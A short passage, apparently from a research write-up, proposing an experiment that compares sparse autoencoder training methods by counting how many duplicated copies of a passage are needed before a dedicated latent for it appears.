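The experiment suggested earlier, in which copies of a new passage are added to the SAE's training data until a latent for it appears, could also compare training methods directly. The researcher would run it on an ordinary SAE and on each alternative, and check whether the general latents still fire on the passage. A useful method would need more copies than the ordinary SAE before a latent for the passage appears, while keeping latents for patterns that are equally rare but occur in many different documents.
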